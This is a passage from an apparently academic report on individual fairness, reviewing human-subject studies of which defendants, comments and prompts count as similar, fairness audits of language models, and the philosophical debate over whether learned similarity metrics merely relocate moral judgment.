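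Jung and colleagues then pooled all 1,432 constraints, as if the students formed a panel, and let the algorithm decide which ones to violate. It matched the unconstrained accuracy with an average violation of about 25%, which they took to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. A court that dropped that quarter would be overruling the students in exactly the cases where their idea of fairness conflicts with accuracy.

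### How far people agree about the same pairs

Shah measured agreement between people directly by having ten annotators judge whether pairs of defendants were similar, based on profiles that left out race. In 500 pairs both defendants were African-American, and in another 500 both were white. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.55 for the African-American pairs and 0.51 for the white pairs. If annotators called half the pairs similar, a kappa of 0.55 would mean any two of them agreed about 77% of the time.

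This is well above chance but far from the unanimity that Ilvento's main results assume. Each pair also came from a single population, so the study didn't test comparisons between a Black and a white defendant, where Dwork and colleagues most wanted human insight.

Shah then asked 30 Black and 30 white respondents how large a gap in risk scores they would accept between two defendants whom the fitted metric counted as similar. Each respondent judged 200 pairs. Black respondents accepted 42% of the gaps and white respondents 50%. Agreement within each panel was lower than for similarity, with kappas of 0.40 and 0.43. The typical Black respondent was as likely to accept as to reject a gap of about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 for the typical white respondent. Shah doesn't conclude that the two populations differ, because the difference between the panels could be due to chance.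 Individuals differed far more than the panels did. On a stricter measure of the acceptable gap, the middle half of the white panel ranged from 0.035 to 0.178, so the choice of panel members can make the standard several times stricter or looser.

Shrinking a classifier's scores towards 0.5 can also satisfy the respondents' limits without changing any decisions. Shah took a classifier that exceeded the acceptable gap for 22% of the sampled pairs and moved every score 90% of the way towards 0.5, which removed the violations. A defendant at 0.9 went to 0.54 and one at 0.1 to 0.46, so a court that detains everyone with a score above 0.5 would still detain the same people. But the scores became nearly useless. Their average squared error rose from 0.211 to 0.244, close to the 0.25 that results from giving everyone a score of 0.5. Researchers who ask only about gaps in scores therefore learn little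 about which decisions people would accept.

### Which facts about a defendant should count

Anyone who writes down a metric has to decide which features get no weight. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 Americans about ten kinds of information that the COMPAS questionnaire collects, and asked whether using each in bail decisions is fair. The detailed results come from 196 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks:

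| Information | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
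| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

People largely agreed about only two of the ten. Among the other 380 people in the sample, whose demographics roughly matched those of the American population, the ranking was similar but opinions varied even more.

To find out why people disagreed, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also asked about eight properties of each kind of information, such as whether it is relevant, reliable or private, whether people can choose it, and whether it causes crime. A single formula predicted a person's fairness judgments from these answers alone about 88% of the time. They argue that if one formula works for nearly everyone, people weigh the properties in much the same way and disagree mainly about the facts, especially about what causes what. If so, better evidence might settle many of the disputes.

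This partly resembles Binns's view that people who disagree about fairness usually disagree about why groups differ. Respondents disagreed most about whether membership of a legally protected group causes a feature and whether using the feature harms such groups, but these were the two properties that didn't significantly help to predict the verdicts. Some people may also have decided first that a question was unfair and then rated it as irrelevant or unreliable. Asking about fairness barely changed the overall distribution of the other answers, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

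Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, tested whether a similarity function should use race, sex or age. They reasoned that if a function is good, people should object when two defendants rated highly similar get opposite predictions. Each time someone calls such an outcome fair, the function's "badness" score goes up by one. If adding race to the function raises this score, race should be left out.

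The researchers took 14 pairs of defendants from Maryland court records. In each pair, one defendant had a "low-risk" prediction and the other had a "high-risk" one. In one pair, for instance, both defendants had 15 arrests, but one had a single conviction and the other had two. The researchers divided 234 American graduates into four groups. One group saw only the defendants' criminal history, and each of the others also saw one demographic feature.

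| Features on display | Answers | Opposite predictions judged fair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal history only | 854 | 54.0% |
| Criminal history and race | 798 | 55.9% |
| Criminal history and sex | 784 | 54.2% |
| Criminal history and age | 840 | 58.5% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Age came closest, but a gap of that size is unremarkable when six comparisons are made. The written reasons differed more. Of the 13 that mentioned race, 11 either called the outcome unfair and said that race should make no difference, or didn't rely on race. Of the 66 that mentioned age, 41 used it to defend the outcome, often arguing that a younger person is more likely to reoffend.

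Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the function should use age and sex but ignore race. The votes don't support this distinction, since displaying race raised the badness score slightly more than displaying sex did. Nguyen and colleagues base it mainly on legal and moral arguments. American courts review classifications by race most strictly, by sex less strictly and by age least strictly. Younger people and men also commit more violence on average, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. They acknowledge that some studies link race to violence too, but they reject this as a reason to use race because other research attributes the link to disadvantaged neighbourhoods. They also give the example of two defendants who differ only in race and get opposite predictions. Almost anyone would call this unfair, but a function that uses race might not class the defendants as similar, and so might miss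 the unfairness.

The experiment has other limits. All four groups judged the same 14 pairs, so it tested only whether displaying a feature changes people's judgments; a similarity function that used race would have picked different pairs. The researchers also paid bonuses to encourage verdicts in line with common sense, which may have made the answers more uniform. Even with only criminal history on display, people accepted opposite predictions for supposedly similar defendants more than half the time. Those answers count against the similarity function in the badness score, but some respondents may have accepted the predictions because a cut-off has to fall somewhere.

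*Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) describes a study that asked participants directly for the distances between pairs of defendants or households. Participants could also tick the reasons for their answers. For defendants, they cited the trend over time in 80.6% of cases and the total in 71.4%. For households, the figures were 75.2% and 60.0%. COMPAS records give only the number of past offences, so a metric built on them treats a man whose ten arrests all date from his youth as similar to one whose ten arrests all came last year.

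One participant noted a big difference between two defendants' arrest totals but added that both had far more arrests than the average person. A Mahalanobis distance on raw counts can't account for this because it depends only on the difference between two people, so 40 and 50 arrests are as far apart as 0 and 10. A designer could fix this by taking the logarithm of the count (after adding one, to allow for zero), but would first need to learn that people think this way.

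### Asking the same person again

The best evidence on whether people stick to their answers comes from a different problem, choosing which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) gave people 60 such choices per session, in three to five sessions over about two weeks. The hypothetical patients differed in eight respects, including years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order.

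The 404 people who completed at least three sessions gave an answer different from their usual one 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but completed fewer sessions. If those who stayed were more conscientious, the true rates may be higher.

People were more likely to change their answer to a repeated choice when the patients were nearly equal by their own standards. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a smaller study of the same problem, also found that people were less consistent about choices they considered difficult. This pattern fits the Bradley-Terry model that Olson and colleagues rely on, in which mistakes become more common as the two options get closer.

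Mistakes at these rates could greatly affect Ilvento's sorting procedure, which asks an arbiter about ten questions to place each of 1,000 people. If she had an independent 6% chance of getting each answer wrong, she would make at least one mistake for 46% of the people. Most of these mistakes would do little damage if she erred only on close comparisons, because a wrong answer would move someone just a few places. Ilvento's relaxed model allows for this by letting the arbiter say that a comparison is too close to call.

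Keswani and colleagues also found signs that people's standards change over time. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and found that a person's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Some people gradually relied more on the feature that mattered most to them, while others kept changing their weights. When models trained on a person's answers were used to predict that person's other choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group.

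Such changes aren't always mistakes. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), several participants changed their minds about which features matter while explaining their choices. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't count, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but that the choices alone rarely show which is which. This complicates Ilvento's proposal that arbiters discuss their disagreements, because if the discussion changes an arbiter's standard, the earlier answers may have to be collected again.

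### Who would make a fit arbiter

Few people in these studies knew as much about the task as Ilvento's arbiter needs to. Jung and colleagues caution that their undergraduates had no stake in COMPAS. They suggest asking prison inmates, but found them too hard to reach. The kidney study asked members of the public, who may decide differently from doctors.

Wang and colleagues' respondents had served on juries, but their bail decisions matched the later arrest data only 62.4% of the time. Selecting for confidence would not have helped much, since they were right 64.9% of the time when highly confident and 61.9% otherwise. The gap varied from person to person. One respondent was right 83% of the time when confident and 59% otherwise, while another was right 58% of the time when confident and 62% otherwise. Even a perfect record of predicting arrests would not show that someone can judge who deserves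 equal treatment, which is a different skill.

Professional judges have the knowledge, but they may not share a standard either. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) models individual judges' decisions and uses three methods to rank the features that best account for them. For one judge, the defendant's age ranks first under all three methods. For another, whether the defendant is female ranks first under two and tenth under the third. Only 17.5% of Nguyen and colleagues' participants thought that a risk tool should use sex at all. The rankings describe what predicts a judge's decisions, which may differ from her reasons, and the change from first to tenth suggests that even a feature's predictive importance depends on the method used to measure it.

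Studies like these can rule out some candidates by showing that a person contradicts herself too often, that a panel is too divided for one metric to represent it, or that people use facts missing from the records. They can also show how many people a panel needs before its average answer stabilizes. But they can't certify anyone as a fit arbiter, because there is no independent record of who is truly similar to check the answers against, and ten annotators with the same prejudice would get a high kappa. Surveys of students and online workers also don't show whether judges, defendants and victims would agree after reading full case files and talking to one another, which is closer to what Ilvento proposes. To find out, researchers would have to ask all of these people about the same pairs, including pairs that cross racial lines, and ask again some weeks later.

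## Similarity between texts and prompts

Each defendant in these studies was a row in a table, so two defendants could differ only in the recorded columns. Texts such as comments, résumés and questions to a chatbot have no fixed set of columns to compare. Changing one word can change what a text means, and two texts that share almost no words can mean the same thing.

Language models also make it harder to measure the distance between outputs, which the Lipschitz condition requires. If a classifier gives each of two comments a probability of being toxic, we can subtract one probability from the other. But when a chatbot answers a request for career advice, it produces several paragraphs, so an auditor needs one measure of similarity for the requests and another for the answers.

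### Swapping one word

The usual shortcut for comparing inputs is to swap one name or group word for another and treat the two texts as similar. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) applied this to classifiers that flag toxic comments on internet forums. One such classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance.

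Their rule covers every text x and every version x′ that results from swapping one identity term for another. It requires that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε,

where f is the predicted probability of toxicity and ε is a small tolerance. This is the same as using a similarity metric that puts swapped versions ε apart and all other pairs 1 apart, where the Lipschitz condition has no effect.

Garg and colleagues tried several ways to enforce the rule. One replaces all identity terms with the same placeholder. Another adds a training penalty that grows with the difference between the classifier's scores for a comment and for the same comment with its identity terms swapped. The table shows the average gap in predicted probability for nontoxic comments.

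| Method | Terms used in training | Other identity terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Penalty, strongest version | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Both methods nearly or completely closed the gap for the 35 terms on the training list without reducing overall performance. They did little to close it for other terms.

### When the swap changes the meaning

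Some word swaps produce texts that deserve different treatment. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People often use the first as an insult but not the second, so a moderator has good reason to delete only the first. This would still count as unfair under a word-swap test. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals, and warn that requiring equal predictions for them can harm the more vulnerable group.

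Their results show this harm. The classifier with the strongest penalty missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary one had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these, about a third, had an asymmetric counterfactual. The penalised classifier also caught 20 that the ordinary one had missed, but none of those had an asymmetric counterfactual.

Garg and colleagues expected asymmetric pairs to be rarer among nontoxic comments, so they tried applying the penalty only to those. The average gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because training had made the network treat different identity terms as nearly the same, even in insults. The approach also misses cases where the original comment is harmless but the swapped version is not, such as when "black power" becomes "white power".

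### Asking people about pairs of comments

Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) let people decide which pairs deserve equal treatment in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*. They also wanted more varied pairs than a single swap can produce. A single swap can't turn "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to temple", for instance, a limitation that Garg and colleagues had pointed out.

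They produced 100,000 candidate pairs from a public collection of online comments, using three methods:

- **Word replacement** (42,500 pairs) used a much longer list of group terms than Garg and colleagues had.
- **Style transfer** (42,500 pairs) removed words from a comment until a classifier could no longer tell that it mentioned a particular group. A second network then filled the gaps with words about another group.
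- **GPT-3** (15,000 pairs), a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, rewrote comments to be about another group or tidied up the results of word replacement.

Dorner and colleagues then asked workers on Mechanical Turk whether it would be unfair for a content moderator to delete one comment and keep the other. As in Jung and colleagues' study of defendants, the workers could require equal treatment, allow a difference in only one direction, or allow any difference. The one-way answers suit asymmetric pairs because they let a worker indicate which comment is worse.

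For training, Dorner and colleagues reduced the answers to a yes-or-no label for whether two comments require equal treatment, which no longer records which comment is worse. They prove that such a label can express everything the Lipschitz condition requires of a classifier that either deletes or keeps each comment. Two such decisions differ by either 0 or 1, so the condition forbids different decisions when the distance between the comments is below 1 and allows them otherwise.

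In the main check, nine workers judged each of 720 pairs. The pairs involved swaps between men and women, Christians and Muslims, and Black and white people.

| Method | Answers calling unequal treatment unfair | Pairs where most workers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word replacement | 85.9% | 97.5% |
| Style transfer | 85.2% | 96.2% |
| GPT-3 | 83.2% | 93.7% |

Majority voting makes the agreement look stronger than it was. The workers had also passed a test that required the intended answer for nine out of ten clear-cut pairs. Support for equal treatment was lower in a random sample of 500 pairs from the whole collection, which covers many more groups. The majority required equal treatment for 78.8% of these pairs, so a rule that treated every generated pair as alike would contradict the majority on about one pair in five.

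### A similarity function learned from the answers

Dorner and colleagues trained a neural network to predict these judgments. It processes both comments together, so it can account for a word's context. In each of six rounds, they asked workers about the 1,000 pairs on which the network was least certain, collecting 5,490 usable labels in total. They then collected two more opinions on each of 500 doubtful pairs that both the worker and the network had classified as similar. For 47% of these pairs, the majority of the three workers disagreed with the first answer.

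On the 500 test pairs, the network's predictions were right 81.1% of the time, only slightly better than the 78.8% from calling every pair similar. For 106 of the pairs, most workers didn't require equal treatment. The network identified about 30 of these and wrongly labeled about 18 of the other 394 as dissimilar. A cut-off that labeled more pairs dissimilar identified about 49 of the 106 but mislabeled about 52 of the others, so overall accuracy fell to 78.3%.

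The network did learn something about meaning. It often marked pairs as not needing the same treatment when a group name such as "Hindus" replaced "boys", because addressing people as "you Hindus" can sound mocking. But what it learned added little when Dorner and colleagues used the pairs to train toxicity classifiers. In the table, equal treatment means the share of pairs the workers approved in which the classifier gave both comments the same label.

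| Pairs used in training | Balanced accuracy | Equal treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.2% | 82.1% |
| Swaps from the list of Garg and colleagues | 87.1% | 92.8% |
| Swaps from the longer list | 87.2% | 95.8% |
| All three methods | 85.9% | 96.5% |
| All three, filtered by the learned function | 85.9% | 97.4% |

The gain from filtering is within the margin of error. Most of the improvement came from having pairs at all, and some came from having more varied pairs. Dorner and colleagues suggest that filtering made little difference because most candidate pairs were already good.

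### Comparing two free-form answers

Chatbots also need a similarity measure for their answers. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents a testing framework called CAFFE. It sends a model two prompts that differ only in the group they mention, then scores how similar the answers are in meaning. The model fails if the score is below a threshold the tester chooses.

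The prompts come from 1,508 stereotypes in an existing dataset. One pair is about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and of straight men. It isn't clear that the answers should be alike, because a well-informed answer about gay men might discuss homophobia, which would be out of place in an answer about straight men. The asymmetry that Garg and colleagues found in comments can therefore also affect questions. Parziale and colleagues accept that some differences are appropriate, and leave the final judgment to the tester.

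One study compared several measures of similarity on answers to 10,858 pairs of prompts, with a threshold of 0.9. One of the measures, latent semantic analysis, compares texts by patterns in which words occur together. Another uses BERT, an older language model, to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then compares the lists. The models that gave the answers date from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Failures, latent semantic analysis | Failures, BERT |
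| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.1% | At most 6.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 88.5% | Below 10% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 92.6% | Below 10% |

An auditor could therefore report that GPT-4o mini is unfair in three-quarters of cases or in hardly any, depending on the measure. Parziale and colleagues chose latent semantic analysis because it flagged the most pairs, but by that criterion the best measure would be one that flagged every pair. Nobody had judged which differences were unfair, so the extra pairs it flagged may be false alarms.

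The threshold matters just as much. Parziale and colleagues defend 0.9 on the grounds that fairness researchers commonly accept deviations of up to 0.1 from perfect equality. That convention doesn't transfer easily to similarity scores, because a score of 0.9 means different things on different measures. In a later test on question answering, the three models failed between 71% and 92% of pairs at 0.9. Their median scores were 0.83, 0.78 and 0.71, so each model would have passed more than half of the pairs at 0.7, the threshold in CAFFE's worked example.

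CAFFE also doesn't check how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Chatbots often vary their wording at random, so a score of 0.85 might be due entirely to that variation and not to the change of group.

### Comparing groups of answers

FiSCo, a method from Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, tries to separate bias from random variation. It works as follows:

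1. The auditor asks the same question many times, for example with ten women's names and ten men's names.
2. A language model splits each answer into separate claims. For any two answers, it checks whether each claim in one is supported by the other, contradicted by it, or neither.
3. The similarity of the two answers is the share of claims that the other answer supports.
4. A statistical test, Welch's t-test, compares the average similarity between the groups with the average similarity within them. A significant difference counts as a sign of bias.

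Suppose a man's answer contains four pieces of advice and a woman's contains the same four plus two more. Eight of the ten claims have support in the other answer, so the similarity is 0.8. If the auditor treats extra claims as harmless unless they contradict something, the similarity is 1. Xu and colleagues recommend the strict version for hiring, healthcare and education, and the looser one for tasks such as rewriting a text in another style.

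Two pairs of texts illustrate the advantage of comparing claims. The texts in one pair say much the same thing about artificial intelligence in different words. In the other pair, a female software engineer plans a master's degree in computer science, while a male mechanical engineer plans one in engineering management.

| Measure | Same meaning, different words | Different degrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
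| Shared words | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| BERTScore | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| FiSCo | 0.89 | 0.27 |

With a threshold of 0.9, BERTScore would fail the pair with the same meaning and pass the pair with different meanings. FiSCo correctly scores the pair with the same meaning higher, but a threshold of 0.9 would fail both. Xu and colleagues interpret the second pair as gender bias because the woman is steered towards more technical training and the man towards leadership. But the two engineers also have different occupations, which might explain the difference.

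In a larger test, annotators read three answers and said which of two was closer to the third, or that they were equally close. This is a triplet query about answers instead of people. FiSCo's measure matched their judgments 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the best alternative. The annotators found the task hard, and their agreement with one another (a kappa of 0.395) was lower than in Shah's studies of defendants.

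The test of whole groups is less reassuring. Xu and colleagues generated answers for pairs of contrasting people, such as a woman who had just graduated and a man with over ten years of experience. FiSCo detected the difference about 75% of the time. But these two people need different career advice, so the test shows that FiSCo can detect differences, whether or not they are unfair.

When both sets of answers were for the same kind of person, FiSCo still reported a difference 33% to 37% of the time, compared with the about 5% expected at the significance level used. One likely cause is that Welch's test assumes the similarity scores are independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The scores are not independent because ten answers per group give 190 scores, and each answer contributes to 19 of them.

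Xu and colleagues then applied FiSCo to nine models, most from 2023 and 2024, and flagged between 5% and 37% of prompts, depending on the model and whether they varied gender, race or age. The false alarm rate may have been different in this experiment, but if it was near a third, false alarms could account for all the apparent bias.

### Telling a model to treat similar questions alike

In *Metric-Fair Prompting*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) put the fairness rule into the prompt. They took 1,273 multiple-choice questions from American medical exams and matched each with the question most similar to it, as measured by a language model's numerical representations of the texts. They then gave both questions to the model Qwen3-14B and instructed it to give similar cases similar scores and to rely on decisive clinical features. Accuracy rose from 68% with single questions to 84% with this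 method.

This doesn't test fairness to persons. The patients are invented, each question has a known correct answer, and Wang and colleagues report only accuracy. To test fairness, they could have changed a patient's race where it was medically irrelevant and counted how often the model's answer changed. They also only prompt the model for similar scores and don't check whether it complies.

Even the gain in accuracy may have little to do with the fairness instruction. The new method also shows two questions at once, asks for the important clinical features and reviews conflicting answers, and Wang and colleagues didn't test these changes without the instruction. They also acknowledge that the results are not always stable.

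Their similarity measure also misses differences that matter for the task. Two of the closest questions, with a similarity of 0.90, refer to the same study of an asthma drug. One asks why a measurement is less precise in one group of patients, and the other asks which statistical method to use. The two questions share most of their text but need unrelated answers.

### Audits of models that rank and advise

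Hiring audits avoid some of these problems because the model returns a decision or a score, which is easier to compare than an essay. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, sent paired résumés to fourteen models, about 24,000 pairs per model for race and 48,000 for gender. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. The models from 2024 or later either favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, or showed no gender gap.

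These figures are averages, but individual fairness concerns each pair. Suppose a model invites only the man for 10% of jobs and only the woman for another 10%. The average gap is zero, yet changing the name changes the decision for one job in five.

The way a prompt asks for a judgment can affect the answer as much as the name in it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which applications differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Whether the model rated or ranked applicants had an effect about as large as the demographic differences. A model can give two identical applicants the same rating, but it has to put one first when it ranks them.

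One response is to report many measures side by side. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) does this for software that ranks résumés by their similarity to a job description. The paper changes the applicant's identity, ranks the new version and applies nine fairness measures, with a margin of error for each. Reporting all nine makes it harder to hide an unfavourable result by choosing a convenient measure, although someone still has to decide what to do when the results conflict.

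All these audits rely on a name being the right thing to change. The pain-management paper cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and other work in which the prose of résumés revealed applicants' identities even after identifying details had been removed. Changing the name leaves those clues in place. To test the effect of dialect, an auditor has to rewrite the whole text and then decide whether the two versions show the same ability, which is again a judgment about who is similar to whom.

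## Whether learning the metric only moves the value judgment

An auditor who changes only the name on a résumé has already decided that names shouldn't count. A college that asks a panel to compare applicants leaves that kind of decision to the panel. In every method described so far, somebody judges who is similar to whom before an algorithm learns anything, which invites the following argument:

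1. The rule that we should treat like cases alike gives no guidance until someone fixes the respects in which cases have to be alike.
2. Fixing those respects is a moral judgment.
3. An algorithm that learns a metric takes this judgment from the people who answer its questions or choose its data.
4. Learning a metric therefore moves the moral judgment somewhere else and doesn't replace it.

Someone could accept all four steps and still think that moving the judgment achieves something, so a critic who says it achieves nothing is making a further claim.

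### Is the principle empty?

The legal scholar Peter Westen (1982) argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* that the principle of treating likes alike has lasted for thousands of years because it has no content. Burton (1982) sets out the reasoning in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*. If the principle covered only people who are alike in every respect, it would apply to nobody, because no two people are. If it covered people alike in some respect, it would require treating everybody the same, because any two people have something in common. So "alike" has to mean alike in a morally relevant respect, and to know which respects those are, we need a rule about who should be treated how. Westen argues that once we have the rule, we can apply it to each person, and the principle of equality adds nothing.

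The two readings that Westen rejects correspond to the two extreme metrics that Räz described. One metric permits any treatment, and the other permits only identical odds for everyone. Useful metrics lie between these extremes, and the Lipschitz condition does not help in choosing one.

It is less clear that having a standard makes comparing people pointless. *The Substance of Equality* (Waldron, 1991), a review of a later book by Westen, discusses the right to demonstrate and the right to vote. If every citizen has a right to demonstrate, we can find out whether the police wronged a protester without asking how they treated anyone else. But the value of a vote depends on how much other people's votes weigh.

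A similarity metric is more like the vote. If Ana and Ben are at distance 0, we can't say anything about Ana's chance of admission until we know Ben's. Someone who knew the right odds for every applicant would not need a metric, but a panel can know that two applicants are alike without knowing what either of them deserves. Westen could answer that the metric and the inequality together are just another rule, which we can state without mentioning equality. Waldron agrees that a comparative rule can be worded that way, but he thinks the important part is which things it says should be in proportion to which others.

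Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, replied that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself. He argued that we still need equality because no other concept captures the idea that it matters when people are treated differently. In lending, this would mean that a bank owes two applicants a reason for giving them different odds, even before anyone has agreed on a metric. The bank might answer that no two applicants are alike, but it would have to defend that answer in public. Westen (1983), in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, maintained that the emptiness lies in the meaning of equality itself. Both positions are compatible with the first step of the argument about metrics, since Chemerinsky grants that equality needs something added to it.

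Burton objects that Westen's test would make rules empty too. The United States Constitution forbids laws that abridge "the freedom of speech". Burton imagines one law against hanging the governor in effigy and another against hanging any person, including the governor. Both acts express a political opinion and harm the governor's interests, and we can't tell from the word "speech" which of them the Constitution protects. Burton suggests that we find the two cases easy because we compare them with clear ones, such as a lecture criticising the governor and the murder of a spouse. Hanging an effigy is more like the lecture, and hanging the governor is more like the murder. Each comparison has the form of a triplet query.

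Burton's example suggests that writing down a rule won't let us avoid comparisons, because we often need them to apply the rule. But he doesn't claim that comparison solves Westen's problem. To see that an effigy is closer to a lecture than to a murder, we have to know which similarities and differences matter, and that depends on values that come from neither the rule nor the comparison.

### Fairness judgments inside the metric

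Fleisher argues for the second step with two imaginary universities. One wants students who will graduate, get high grades and find jobs. It trains a system on its past decisions, which favored white applicants over Black applicants with equivalent records, and the system learns the same preference. The preference predicts success well, because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other university adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores, since the test may be biased and these applicants typically have less access to test preparation.

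Each university can write a metric that its decisions satisfy. The discriminatory university's metric places a white and a Black applicant with identical records some distance apart, because race helps to predict success. The other university's metric places a white applicant with a score of 1400 close to a Black applicant with 1250. Both metrics take race into account. Fleisher thinks it is clear that the discriminatory university acts unfairly and the other acts fairly, or at least less unfairly, but nothing in the idea of similarity explains why. The explanation requires a moral judgment about when a university may consider race.

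Better data wouldn't help the discriminatory university, because its predictions are already accurate. A metric could measure likely success perfectly and still be the wrong metric for fairness. Ilvento accepts this, stressing that predictive accuracy doesn't fully determine the metric, which has to reflect judgments of similarity that fair-minded people would agree with.

Waldron shows that even a comparison that looks purely factual depends on its purpose. Two objects may weigh 15.71 and 16.01 ounces on a laboratory balance and both weigh one pound on a grocer's scale. Someone who wants educated citizens to have extra votes can point to differences in IQ scores. A supporter of equal votes needn't dispute the scores, because she thinks voting requires only the basic capacity to reason, which a much cruder measure can capture. A panel makes the same kind of choice when it decides whether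 ten points on a test amount to a distance of 0.1 or 0.01.

Fleisher concludes that individual fairness can't define fairness without being circular, because anyone who applies the rule must first know which differences it is fair to count. He adds that even if similar treatment is necessary for fairness, necessary conditions can be uninformative. For example, being born on Earth has so far been necessary for getting into college.

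Fleisher considers two replies. The first appeals to reflective equilibrium, Rawls's name for adjusting our principles and our judgments about cases until they fit together. If individual fairness survives that process, we are justified in accepting it. Fleisher answers that this wouldn't make it a definition of fairness, since most of our justified beliefs don't define anything. The second reply gives up the claim to a definition and treats the metric as a way of collecting moral judgments people have already made, so that we can use the Lipschitz condition to find decisions that conflict with them. Fleisher calls this promising for tasks that allow a coherent metric.

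The second reply is better than it may sound. Defining fairness with such a metric is circular, but the metric is still useful because modest judgments can support much broader conclusions. If a panel agrees only that family wealth shouldn't count in admissions, it hasn't decided anybody's chance of getting in. But an auditor can use that one judgment to help poor applicants, by objecting to every system that gives them worse odds than rich applicants with the same record.

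The moral judgment also needn't be arbitrary. Waldron argues that a deeper idea of equality, the duty to show equal concern for everyone, can help us choose between standards. His example is Israel's distribution of gas masks during the Iraqi missile attacks of 1991. By his account, the government gave masks to its citizens but not to people in the occupied territories, and explained that there weren't enough for everyone. He compares this policy with giving masks first to rescue workers or first to the people most at risk.

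Suppose people with a sealed room have a 10% risk of harm in an attack and everyone else has a 50% risk. Giving masks to people without a sealed room brings their risk down towards 10%. Giving masks to rescue workers slightly improves everyone's chances, including those of people who go without. Reserving the masks for citizens does nothing for noncitizens, so Waldron rejects it. A metric for distributing masks could therefore take account of risk or rescue work, but it couldn't put two people far apart just because one is a citizen. Waldron admits that equal concern doesn't settle whether rescue workers or the most vulnerable should come first.

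Westen, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, holds that the word "equal" is redundant in "a right to equal concern" because this is just a right to concern that everyone has. Waldron doesn't dispute the grammatical point, but he thinks the word is worth keeping because people have often justified unequal treatment by claiming that some human beings are worth more than others.

### What arbiters bring with them

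Ilvento requires her arbiters to be free of explicit bias. Fleisher objects that this requirement doesn't cover biases people don't know they have. He cites about five decades of psychological research on systematic errors in human judgment, including errors involving race and gender.

Asking more people doesn't remove an error they share. Suppose two applicants are really 0.3 apart, and each arbiter's answer is off by about 0.1 in a random direction. The average of 100 independent answers will typically be within about 0.01 of the truth. But if every arbiter also overstates the distance by 0.1 because one applicant has a foreign accent, the average will be near 0.4. The lender may then give the two applicants chances of approval that differ by 10 percentage points more than they should, and the large panel makes the wrong number look well established.

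Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that such biases are unconscious and think that people in the studies conceal prejudices they are aware of. Fleisher replies that concealed prejudice would distort a metric just as much. Ilvento's requirement would also be hard to enforce against people who lie about their views. But Fleisher's evidence concerns human judgment in general, so it establishes a risk without showing how much bias would end up in a metric.

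Fleisher writes that he knows of no explicit discussion of implicit bias in research on learning these metrics. Ilvento suggests having other arbiters repeat a comparison with race or gender hidden, which would at least partly test for such bias. Fleisher recommends checking decisions against group measures of fairness, which can reveal a bias that no single comparison would show. He grants that group measures can also be biased. Choosing one also takes a moral judgment if, as Binns argues, the right group measure depends on why the groups differ.

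Fleisher acknowledges that moral philosophy has the same problem. Philosophers routinely treat people's reactions to particular cases as evidence, and those reactions can be prejudiced too. They check the reactions against accepted principles and the best available theories, and few suggest ignoring the reactions altogether. The risk of bias is therefore a good reason to check what arbiters say, but it is no special reason to prefer principles written by a committee, since its members may have the same biases.

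### The choices that remain

The third step is true of every method this report covers, but the people who answer the questions supply only part of the judgment. Someone also has to choose those people and decide what to ask them, which facts to show them, what form the metric may take, how to combine conflicting answers and what sets the scale. The table shows where these choices arise in four families of methods, which use comparisons (Ilvento; Olson and colleagues), numerical distances (Kim and colleagues), flags (Gillen and colleagues; Bechavod and colleagues) and comparable cases (Mukherjee and colleagues).

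| Choice | Comparisons | Numerical distances | Flags | Comparable cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
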